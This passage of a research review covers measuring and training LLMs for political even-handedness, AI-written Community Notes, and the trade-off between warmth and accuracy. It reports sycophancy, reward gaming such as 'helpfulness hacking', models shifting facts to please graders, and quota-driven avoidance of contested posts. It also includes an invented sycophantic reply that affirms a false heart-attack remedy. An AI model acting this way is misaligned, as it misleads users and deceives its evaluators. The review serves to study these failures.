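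In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), participants saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's. A short instruction to be neutral made the models seem less left-leaning, especially to Republicans, and made users more satisfied.

Hall later wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers without a slant. In PARETO, by contrast, participants slightly preferred answers that took their side. One possible reason for the difference is that Hall grouped answers by how slanted people thought they were, and readers may not notice the slant in an answer they like. In PARETO, the researchers decided beforehand which side each one-sided answer would take, so its estimate of how much approval an answer loses by being balanced is probably more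 reliable.

Such results also go out of date quickly. In late summer 2025, Hall and colleagues' participants rated Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models, but the later version of Grok in PARETO had almost no lean on average.

A second alternative is to measure how many viewpoints an answer represents. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, call their measure OvertonScore, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions a society treats as reasonable. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States and asked each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective.

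Software then grouped people who had voted alike, using a method adapted from Polis. A viewpoint counts as covered if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4, and the score is the share of viewpoints covered:

coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints found

On gun control, the software found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version, which counts people instead of viewpoints, would give it 0.66. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

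The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Choosing the model that best represented each viewpoint would raise the score to only 0.69. The strict cut-off makes these results sound much worse than PARETO's. The cut-off, a 4 on this scale, corresponds to 0.75 on PARETO's. PARETO's balanced answers averaged 0.68 and 0.69, so on average they would have failed with both sides, although the two surveys asked different questions.

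The standards can also conflict. Adding another viewpoint to an answer can't lower its coverage as long as the readers it already represents still feel represented, but it may lower approval by making the answer longer or annoying people who reject the new view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality), though with only seven models this could easily be chance. Still, a bland, centrist answer could plausibly seem neutral while leaving many people out.

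Approval is the better target for a developer who wants an answer both sides will accept, because refusals and overlong lists of opinions both score poorly on it. Coverage is more useful for noticing that a dispute has more than two sides.

### How companies test their own models

Companies use language models for most of the grading. Anthropic has reported on political bias in each new model since February 2025, using pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite political sides. A pair might ask for an essay in favour of each party's health policy. The test checks whether the model helps equally with both, acknowledges opposing views and avoids refusing. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), the company accepts that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias.

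The choice of grader affects the result. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade answers in one version of the test, then repeated part of it with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them was neutral in tone but had not done what the user asked.

OpenAI's test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. It graded the answers on five kinds of bias, including whether the chatbot gives personal opinions, frames an issue from one side or amplifies the user's political rhetoric. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models, with moderate bias remaining on emotionally charged prompts. The Decoder adds that strongly liberal prompts caused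 more bias than conservative ones. PARETO's participants also gave lower ratings to answers to charged prompts, so these prompts were harder by both measures. But OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* explains that the test excludes web search, so it can't detect bias in a chatbot's choice of sources.

Meta said it wanted its Llama 4 models to articulate both sides of contentious issues without favouring some views. In PARETO, one of those models, Llama Maverick, scored 0.10 lower with conservatives than with liberals, so it had not met Meta's goal by the standard of equal approval.

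Hall objects to companies grading themselves, partly because the public is unlikely to trust the results. Hall's team also found that language models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. Stray and colleagues add that the companies disclose too little about their methods and treat every dispute as liberal against conservative. These are good reasons to check the companies' scores against human ratings, but automated tests are still useful because a company can't survey thousands of people every time it adjusts a model.

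How biased a model appears can depend heavily on what the grader looks for. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an independent check of newer models posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for left-leaning arguments, but only 21.1% failed to present right-leaning arguments in substance. The post describes Claude Opus 4.8 as much more balanced. Language models did most of this grading too.

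The company tests also use single questions, whereas real users often reveal their politics as they chat. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. The scripted users differed only in their politics, and they all asked the same questions and pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT agreed with whichever side the user was on, while Grok agreed only with conservatives. Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and Google's Gemma took no position with anyone.

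Timoneda counts answers that take no position as refusals, so some of these refusals may be close to what maximum equal approval requires. GPT's behaviour is the bigger problem for that standard, because if a chatbot tells each side what it wants to hear, both may approve equally even though neither has read an answer the other would accept. PARETO avoids this by showing both sides the same answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports a related problem, that models cover fewer viewpoints when they have information about the user's beliefs.

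### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no test could certify a chatbot as truly neutral. The middle of the political spectrum is also a political position. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. There are also technical obstacles, because people choose the training data and rate the answers, and a model that is balanced on average can still give individual answers that are biased.

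They nevertheless think developers should try to get closer to neutrality, and describe eight ways to do so. In a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or include a label that discloses its bias. Other approaches apply to a whole system, such as treating all users alike, or to the whole market, where people could choose among chatbots with different leanings. Each approach has drawbacks. For instance, refusals are safe but frustrating, while an answer with many views can be tiring to read and can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

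People may also find an answer unfair even when it presents several views. When Fisher and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it gave more than one view in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions. Yet participants in a study by Westwood and colleagues rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted of those they judged.

Drawing on research into mediation, Stray and colleagues respond that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people on both sides. A mediator can do this without being free of any viewpoint, as long as both parties continue to accept them, and a survey can measure that acceptance. This answers much of the objection, because two developers with different politics could run the same survey and agree on which answer did best.

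But even with measurement, someone still has to decide which groups count as sides, which is harder with fringe positions, and why each side's approval should carry equal weight. "Neutral" may therefore be too strong a word for the winning answer. "Acceptable to both of these groups" would be more accurate, and enough for most of what Stray wants the standard to do.

### Approval and lasting trust

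Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether they could trust the AI and whether they would use it again. People who approved of an answer tended to agree with both statements, and Stray and colleagues conclude that aiming for equal approval also builds trust on all sides. That conclusion is too strong, because participants filled in all the ratings within minutes of reading a short answer, and somebody who liked it would probably have rated everything about it highly. Participants also agreed less with the two statements about the AI than with those about the answer.

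Trust would be harder to maintain in a real chatbot. Users know which company made it and may have heard that it is biased. They might admire one balanced answer but be tired of the format by the fiftieth. They might discover that a rival product agrees with them. A loss of 0.06 on a rating scale seems small, but PARETO didn't let anyone choose between a balanced chatbot and a partisan one, so we can't tell from it how many people would switch.

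Researchers could run a better test by randomly assigning people on both sides of several issues to a balanced chatbot or to one that takes their side, then following them for months. They could record who keeps using the chatbot, who checks its claims elsewhere, and whether people still trust it after it tells them something unwelcome. They should also ask how participants feel about their opponents. PARETO's questions were all about the answer or the AI, so a reader could have approved of a balanced answer on gun control without thinking any better of people on the other side.

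## What happens when language models are built to win approval from both sides?

Stray's team produced the balanced answers in PARETO by prompting a model, then surveyed people about them. Other developers use expected approval from both sides to select text or to train a model to write it. They estimate that approval with a model that predicts people's votes, ratings from a crowd of people who usually disagree, or a language model that grades answers for balance. Each method has produced text that scores well on its own measure, but few of the studies checked any facts, so it is much less clear whether the text also leaves people better informed.

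### Predicting how people will vote

The best-known system that predicts votes is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in the UK used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works in five steps:

1. Each person writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts a batch of possible group statements.
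3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings to choose what the group sees.
5. People criticise the result, and the models revise it in the same way.

To combine the rankings, the team used the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. Suppose the predictions for a group of five look like this:

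| Predicted ranking, best first | People |
|---|---|
| Lower the age; try it in local elections; keep it at 18 | 2 |
| Try it in local elections; lower the age; keep it at 18 | 1 |
| Keep it at 18; try it in local elections; lower the age | 2 |

The local trial beats each of the others by 3 votes to 2, although only one person ranks it first. The method therefore favors compromises, but it is still majority rule. If three of the five ranked lowering the age first, that statement would win even if the other two hated it.

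More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), about 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the statements included dissenting views instead of appealing only to the majority. The mediators were other participants rather than trained professionals, so 56% is a modest advantage. The groups' opinions also moved closer together, and a trial with a representative UK sample gave similar results.

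The predicted rankings are the weak point. Suppose a system drafts 16 equally popular statements, and its predictions of their support have a typical error of 5 percentage points. The highest prediction will be about 9 points too high on average, because the system picks whichever draft it has overrated most. Drafting more statements increases this error. The Habermas Machine limits the effect by having the group's members themselves vote at the end.

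A real vote still can't show whether the members understand each other better. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A vague statement can meet that definition. Researchers could test understanding by asking people to describe the other side's view before and after the discussion, and having the other side rate how fair the descriptions are. If people who used the machine did no better than people who just read each other's opinions, the machine would be producing agreeable text but adding little to their understanding.

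Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites two of them. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Palomo Hernández points out that the choice of target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The voting-age example supports this second point, since a rule based on each side's approval could pick a different winner.

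*Habermolt* (2026) points out that the Habermas Machine saves work for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. The paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would make discussions much less work, but it would add another prediction that could be wrong, because a representative has to guess how the person it represents would respond to an argument that person has never heard.

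### AI note writers on X

People vote on Community Notes written by AI programs just as they vote on everyone else's, so these programs are judged by humans rather than by predictions of human judgments. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI and run its most prolific AI writer, so they are partly reporting on their own product.

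A new program's notes stay hidden from raters until its 50 most recent submissions pass three automatic checks.

| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Links | At least 95% of the notes have working links. |
| Abuse | A classifier clears at least 98% of the notes of harassment and abuse. |
| Predicted helpfulness | At least 30% of the notes score above the bottom fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% score below the bottom twentieth. |

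The scores in the last row come from a model that predicts whether a note addresses the post's claims without giving opinions. The checks require a note's link to work, but they don't test whether the link supports the note or whether the note is true. Of the 65 accounts that had started this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

After that, the number of notes a program can submit depends on its recent success:

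hit rate = (notes displayed − notes rejected) ÷ all notes

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Suppose raters approved 15 of a program's last 100 notes, rejected 3 and reached no verdict on the rest. Its hit rate is 12%, so it can write up to 110 notes a day. If raters reject eight of its last ten notes that got a verdict, the limit drops to two a day.

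The quota rewards better notes, but it also rewards skipping posts that will probably end in deadlock, because even an accurate note lowers the hit rate if it splits the raters. SpaceXAI's program, the Community Writer, estimates a note's chance of success before drafting it. In its largest feed, this filter removed 83% of the posts. The feed had included 73% of the posts on which humans wrote successful notes, but only 56% of them were left after filtering. Miller and colleagues filter posts to save raters' time, which is a fair reason, but they don't report whether the filter drops political posts more than others.

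For the remaining posts, two versions of Grok do the research and write draft notes, and other models discard the weak ones. Once ratings arrive, the program deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

### Half of the published notes

AI writers' share of the notes that readers see has grown very fast. It was 5% to 10% in autumn 2025, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of these notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, X's own Community Writer alone wrote 52%, and its notes received 55% of the views, although users still choose which notes are shown.

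The number of human-written notes displayed each day probably fell by at least a tenth between September 2025 and September 2026, although Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The total displayed each day rose by 86%, but if the Community Writer still wrote 52% of them in September 2026, everyone else's notes came to 0.48 × 1.86, or about 89% of the old total. AI writers may not be the cause, since Indicator reports that requests, ratings and contributor numbers had already fallen after X launched Grok, which users can ask whether a post is true.

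Miller and colleagues also point out that 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI notes. They take this as a sign that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. That's plausible for some posts, but there may be others where no human wanted to write a note in the first place.

### Do raters prefer AI notes?

Outside researchers disagree about whether AI notes are more likely to win raters' approval. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a June 2026 study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) compares notes published between February and early May 2026. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts.

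| Study | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker (same posts) | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first two comparisons don't separate the quality of the notes from the choice of posts, so AI writers that pick promising posts will look good even if their notes are ordinary. Li and Bakker's comparison avoids this problem but puts the AI notes at a disadvantage, because X let their program see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes appeared before the AI notes, and they gathered more ratings.

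The R Street Institute also calculated how often notes succeed once raters reach a verdict:

success rate = displayed ÷ (displayed + rejected)

AI notes had a success rate of 88.8%, and human notes 68.5%. Together with the display rates, this implies that about 80% of AI notes and 87% of human notes never got a verdict. A program can also raise its success rate without writing better notes, by deleting failing notes before raters can reject them, as the Community Writer now does. The institute's measure of rater effort is more useful. Raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that reached readers and 908 for every human one.

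The individual ratings in Li and Bakker's study give the best picture of who likes the AI notes. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), neutral and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. No group rated the AI notes lower, so the smaller gain on the right isn't a failure to bridge.

Raters' reasons are more useful for telling informative notes from merely pleasing ones. Raters who found a note at least somewhat helpful were more likely to say it had good sources if it was written by AI (58%, against 51% for human notes). Those who found fault were less likely to call AI notes biased or argumentative (15% against 22%). But they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% against 23%) and were more likely to say AI notes weren't needed (37% against 26%), often because the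 program had corrected a joke as if it were a serious claim.

The clearest advantages of the AI notes are in tone and sourcing. Their sources seem to be better. Li and Bakker found that the AI notes cited outlets with higher ratings for factual reporting, although they could find ratings for only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes. Nobody in these studies had experts check whether the AI notes were right.

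CJR found one AI note that treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in 2021, and it reports that an AI program wrote the false "No Kings" draft that Senator Cruz relied on. Human raters kept both off the platform. That is reassuring about crude mistakes, but raters would find it harder to stop a subtle one that suits both sides.

### Running a writer, and revising its drafts

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes running a program that watches for requests for notes about US elections. Several models sort the posts, draft notes and check each other's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

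Finding the facts was surprisingly hard. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and an official may answer a rumour only on Facebook or X, where the program often can't read the reply. The program then can't use the information until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it elsewhere. The rater vote doesn't help with this problem, which arises before any question of balance.

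The vote is also an obstacle to notes on partisan topics. AI programs' notes on the Los Angeles ballot-counting rumour failed, as did the human ones. A writer that optimizes for approval would learn to avoid such rumours. This would look like an improvement to raters, because they would see fewer notes that fail, but readers would lose corrections on the subjects where they may need them most.

X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes at the request of successful contributors, and others rate the draft and suggest changes. This resembles the Habermas Machine's cycle of drafts and criticism. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that raters considered them more helpful after revision. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement,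 which is desirable in a fact-checker.

Even so, only 1.8% of the collaborative notes reached readers. They received few ratings, and 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. In the Habermas Machine, the people who criticise a draft also judge the revision, whereas on X mostly different people judge it, so the revision may address objections that its new raters never had.

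### Training a model on the ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training models on Community Notes ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would first learn to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft. Software would then use those predictions in the Community Notes formula to calculate the expected note intercept, which is the helpfulness left after allowing for raters' leniency and viewpoint. Training would make the model more likely to write drafts with high expected scores. Unlike the usual training on pooled votes, this method wouldn't let the larger camp outvote the smaller one.

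(The name has a second meaning. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses it for training on citations, where a paper only has to be popular and nobody has to win over opponents.)

Li and colleagues, some of whom work for Community Notes, warn that a model might learn "helpfulness hacking", which means writing notes that sound neutral and well supported but aren't accurate. It might also settle on one bland style that offends nobody. Suppose a post exaggerates a crime figure. A note giving the correct figure has an expected score of 0.38, because some raters distrust the source, while a note saying that the figure "lacks important context" has an expected score of 0.43. Only the second passes the threshold of 0.40, so training would favour it, even though it gives readers almost no information. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try new styles or lines of research. This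 might reduce blandness, but notes in a new style can still be inaccurate.

The Community Writer already uses part of the idea. One of its two drafting models is a version of Grok that SpaceXAI trained on Community Notes data, including what people had previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues measured how raters judged the Community Writer's notes, but not how accurate the notes were.

Researchers could find out more at fairly low cost. Fact-checkers could grade notes by the specially trained Grok and the ordinary one, including drafts that never reached readers, without knowing which model wrote each note. The grades would show whether the training makes notes more accurate as well as better liked, or only teaches the model to please raters. Researchers could also show raters polished but false notes in a closed experiment, to measure how many they approve.

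### Letting another model reward balance

Human ratings are slow and scarce, so some researchers use a language model as the judge. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) want models to treat matched subjects from the left and right the same way. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 wrote a long attack on Christianity when asked, but declined to write a blanket attack on Islam and gave a more guarded critique instead.

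Their method, Political Consistency Training, uses two sets of prompts. On one set, the judge scores only how directly and thoughtfully an answer helps. On the other set, it compares the answer with two "anchor" answers that a model wrote in advance, one leaning left and one leaning right. It then places the answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward for a 3. The judge also scores this answer's helpfulness, and the software multiplies the two results:

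reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

Multiplying the two parts guards against empty hedging. The table uses invented values between 0 and 1 to show what would happen if the software averaged the parts instead.

| Answer to a question about gun control | Balance | Helpfulness | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a complex issue, and people feel strongly on both sides." | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
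| Detailed, but clearly leans one way | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Detailed and even-handed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

If the reward were an average, the empty answer would score higher than the slanted one and two-thirds as high as the good one. Because the reward is a product, the empty answer scores only a quarter as high as the good one, so adding substance raises the reward far more.

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on roughly 500 prompts of each kind, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. GPT-5.5 then graded the results on the first two measures below.

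| Measure | Before training | After training | Best other model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment consistency (similar tone and framing for matched subjects) | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% |
| Anthropic's paired-request test | 82% | 98% | 91% |

These are large gains from about a thousand prompts. The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading, though, because the metric is the average helpfulness of the answers. A model that fully helped one side and half-helped the other would get 75%, and a model that half-helped both would get 50%, even though only the second is consistent. Anthropic's test compares the two sides directly, so the 98% is better evidence of equal treatment.

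It is unclear whether the model became fairer or only learned to write what the judge scores highly. Qwen probably didn't just exploit a quirk of Gemini, because a different model graded the results, and Phan and colleagues found that other judges ranked the models in the same order. But the judges in training and testing used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, and they may miss the same problems. The anchors are another weakness, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. If the left-leaning anchor is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint between them is right of center.

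No conservatives or liberals read the answers. A survey like PARETO that compared the model's answers from before and after training would show whether people on both sides approve of the change. A harder test would use questions on which one anchor contains a false claim. If the trained model stops correcting the claim in order to stay near the midpoint, it has learned to score well with the judge by giving readers less accurate answers.

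Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, score liberal and conservative argument separately to avoid the midpoint of a single scale. On a single scale, an answer that makes both cases well and an answer that makes neither can both score 3. With two scores, the first answer is high on both and the second is low on both. The reward is a weighted sum of many such scores, so it is easy for anyone to see what it favours, and it is also easy to change. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument, the trained models moved to the right, even on topics left out of training. A developer could adjust the same weights to build a partisan chatbot.

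### Telling the model who is judging

Evaluation-conditioned training starts from the assumption that the feedback is flawed, and it doesn't reward balance. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model entirely on slanted political articles, each labelled with its slant, such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". They then tested the model with the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. They hoped that a model that had learned what the labels mean could infer what an unbiased evaluator would want.

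| Model | Even-handed on Anthropic's test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Trained on slanted articles, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

Correct labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness the model had lost from training on slanted articles. Shuffled labels had no effect, so the extra text in the prompt can't explain the gain. A developer with a choice would still do better not to train on slanted articles, so the method is useful only when biased feedback is all there is, which may be common. One Claude model wrote the training articles and another graded the answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the results as showing only the direction of the effect.

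These figures aren't comparable with the 98% from Political Consistency Training, because the two teams trained different models and one was trying to improve a model, the other to limit damage.

Harris and colleagues' second experiment is more helpful for studying whether a model tries to please an imaginary evaluator, because its questions have known answers. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Telling a user that a wrong answer was wrong always earned 1 point. Agreeing with a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how "suggestible" the evaluator was, so the model often scored higher by agreeing that 3 + 4 = 8. The prompt included the evaluator's level of suggestibility. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all.

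Models trained with correct labels accepted 22% of the wrong answers, compared with 48% for models trained without labels. The result was unreliable, since the model failed to learn the difference in three of the nine training runs. In the other six, the same model accepted more wrong answers when the label described a more suggestible evaluator.

Researchers could run the same test on any model trained to win approval from both sides. They could ask it factual questions about guns or immigration, tell it in turn that liberals, conservatives or professional fact-checkers will grade the answer, and compare the facts it gives. A change in tone or emphasis may be harmless, but if the crime figures change too, the model has learned to adjust its facts to suit the grader.

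## Can compassionate wording make a chatbot less reliable?

Training a chatbot to give warmer answers can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with people who are wrong. Researchers disagree about how much of this effect comes from the warmth itself, because extra training of any kind can weaken a model. Some newer tests suggest that a chatbot can be kind and still correct people if its developers aim for both.

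### Three replies to a frightened user

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their father had a heart attack last year, that they are terrified of another while the two of them are alone, and that at least they know hard coughing will stop it. That belief is false. The chatbot could reply in any of these ways:

| What the reply does | Made-up reply |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges the feeling | "That sounds terrifying, and I'm sorry. But coughing won't stop a heart attack. If he has chest pain, call an ambulance at once." |
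| Agrees with the claim | "That sounds terrifying, and I'm sorry. You're right that coughing hard can stop it, so you already know what to do." |
| Encourages attachment | "That sounds terrifying, and I'm sorry. Coughing won't stop it, so call an ambulance. And come to me whenever you're scared. Nobody understands you like I do." |

A compassion classifier would probably give all three a high score, because they open with the same sympathetic sentence and Jigsaw's definition of compassion doesn't mention truth. The second reply could lead to the father's death. The third gives sound medical advice but encourages the user to rely on the chatbot instead of on other people.

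The second reply is sycophantic because it agrees with a false belief, but sycophancy doesn't require a warm tone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to The Decoder, giving the chatbot a neutral tone made no difference to these effects.

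The 2025 preprint of the same title reports that participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Yet its replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is something a bridging chatbot should do.

### What warmth training did to five models

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, first released in 2025, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of warmth directly. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

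The rewriting instructions in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) specified the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings and an inclusive "we". The training therefore combined acknowledgement with closeness, and the study can't separate their effects.

The original and warm versions of each model then answered the same questions in their own words.

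| Test | Questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical knowledge) | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 125 | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 500 | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so an average rise of 7.4 percentage points is substantial. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the message contained both an emotion and a false belief, as in the heart attack example. The range given in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above the average for plain questions.

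Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a maths test and a multiple-choice knowledge test, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Prompting models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to lower accuracy, though by less and not as consistently.

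The most important check trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. But a terse style might itself improve accuracy and so hide some damage from the retraining. Training the models on the original replies would have been a better control.

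### A rebuttal with the missing control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added that control. They trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations. One version of each learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. Averaging their published scores across the three models gives:

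| Correct answers | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

The warm models did no worse than those trained on the original replies. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the mismatch between the training data and the tests, since a model trained on long conversations may get worse at short factual questions regardless of its tone.

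This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't settle it. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, so the retraining may have done more damage to the models. Shi and colleagues also tested only small models, and they used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which leave a model little room to soften a correction. Their explanation also doesn't account for the cold models, which learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and lost little or no accuracy.

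Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. One version was warm throughout, while the other matched its tone to the task: direct for maths and law, firm when a user pushed for agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Both versions kept most of their factual accuracy.

Their results on honesty are less reassuring. One test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise gives as its belief. The average score fell from 50% to 35% for the three models that were always warm, and each of them scored lower, but it was 52% for the models with matched tones. Warmth may therefore harm honesty more than it harms factual knowledge. However, this experiment had no neutral version, and the firm replies may have taught the models to maintain their positions under pressure. Rewarding a model directly for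 empathy also weakened its honesty and factual recall, but Shi and colleagues tried this only once, with a single model.

### Aiming for kindness and accuracy together

If warmth and accuracy conflict only because developers train for one at a time, rewarding both should help. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest doing so, and also training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. So far, the best evidence that a model can be both warm and accurate comes from changing its instructions rather than its training.

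Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had an AI model play users who press a chatbot for a preferred answer over five messages. Another model judged the chatbot on two separate scales. The first covers sycophancy, such as giving way without new evidence or offering undeserved praise. The second covers whether the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user. The table shows how often two of the chatbots failed.

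| Instructions to the chatbot | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: handling of feelings | GPT-6-Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6-Astra: handling of feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Hold firm, with proportionate warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Asking only for accuracy made the chatbots much less sycophantic but often cold. Asking for both accuracy and compassion cut sycophancy by more than half without making them colder. Two other models, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, showed much the same pattern. A developer would have chosen the cold version if they measured only sycophancy, and might have missed the sycophancy if they measured only compassion.

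Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the combined instructions to do well on their own scoring rules, so the result may not hold in other conversations. Even with those instructions, Gemini failed the sycophancy test in a quarter of conversations. They found that 94% of sycophancy failures came after the chatbot's first reply. Single-question tests, like those in the warmth studies, would miss most of these failures.

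### Loneliness and dependence

A chatbot can give accurate answers and still encourage people to depend on it. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied this risk in a four-week experiment with 981 people (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

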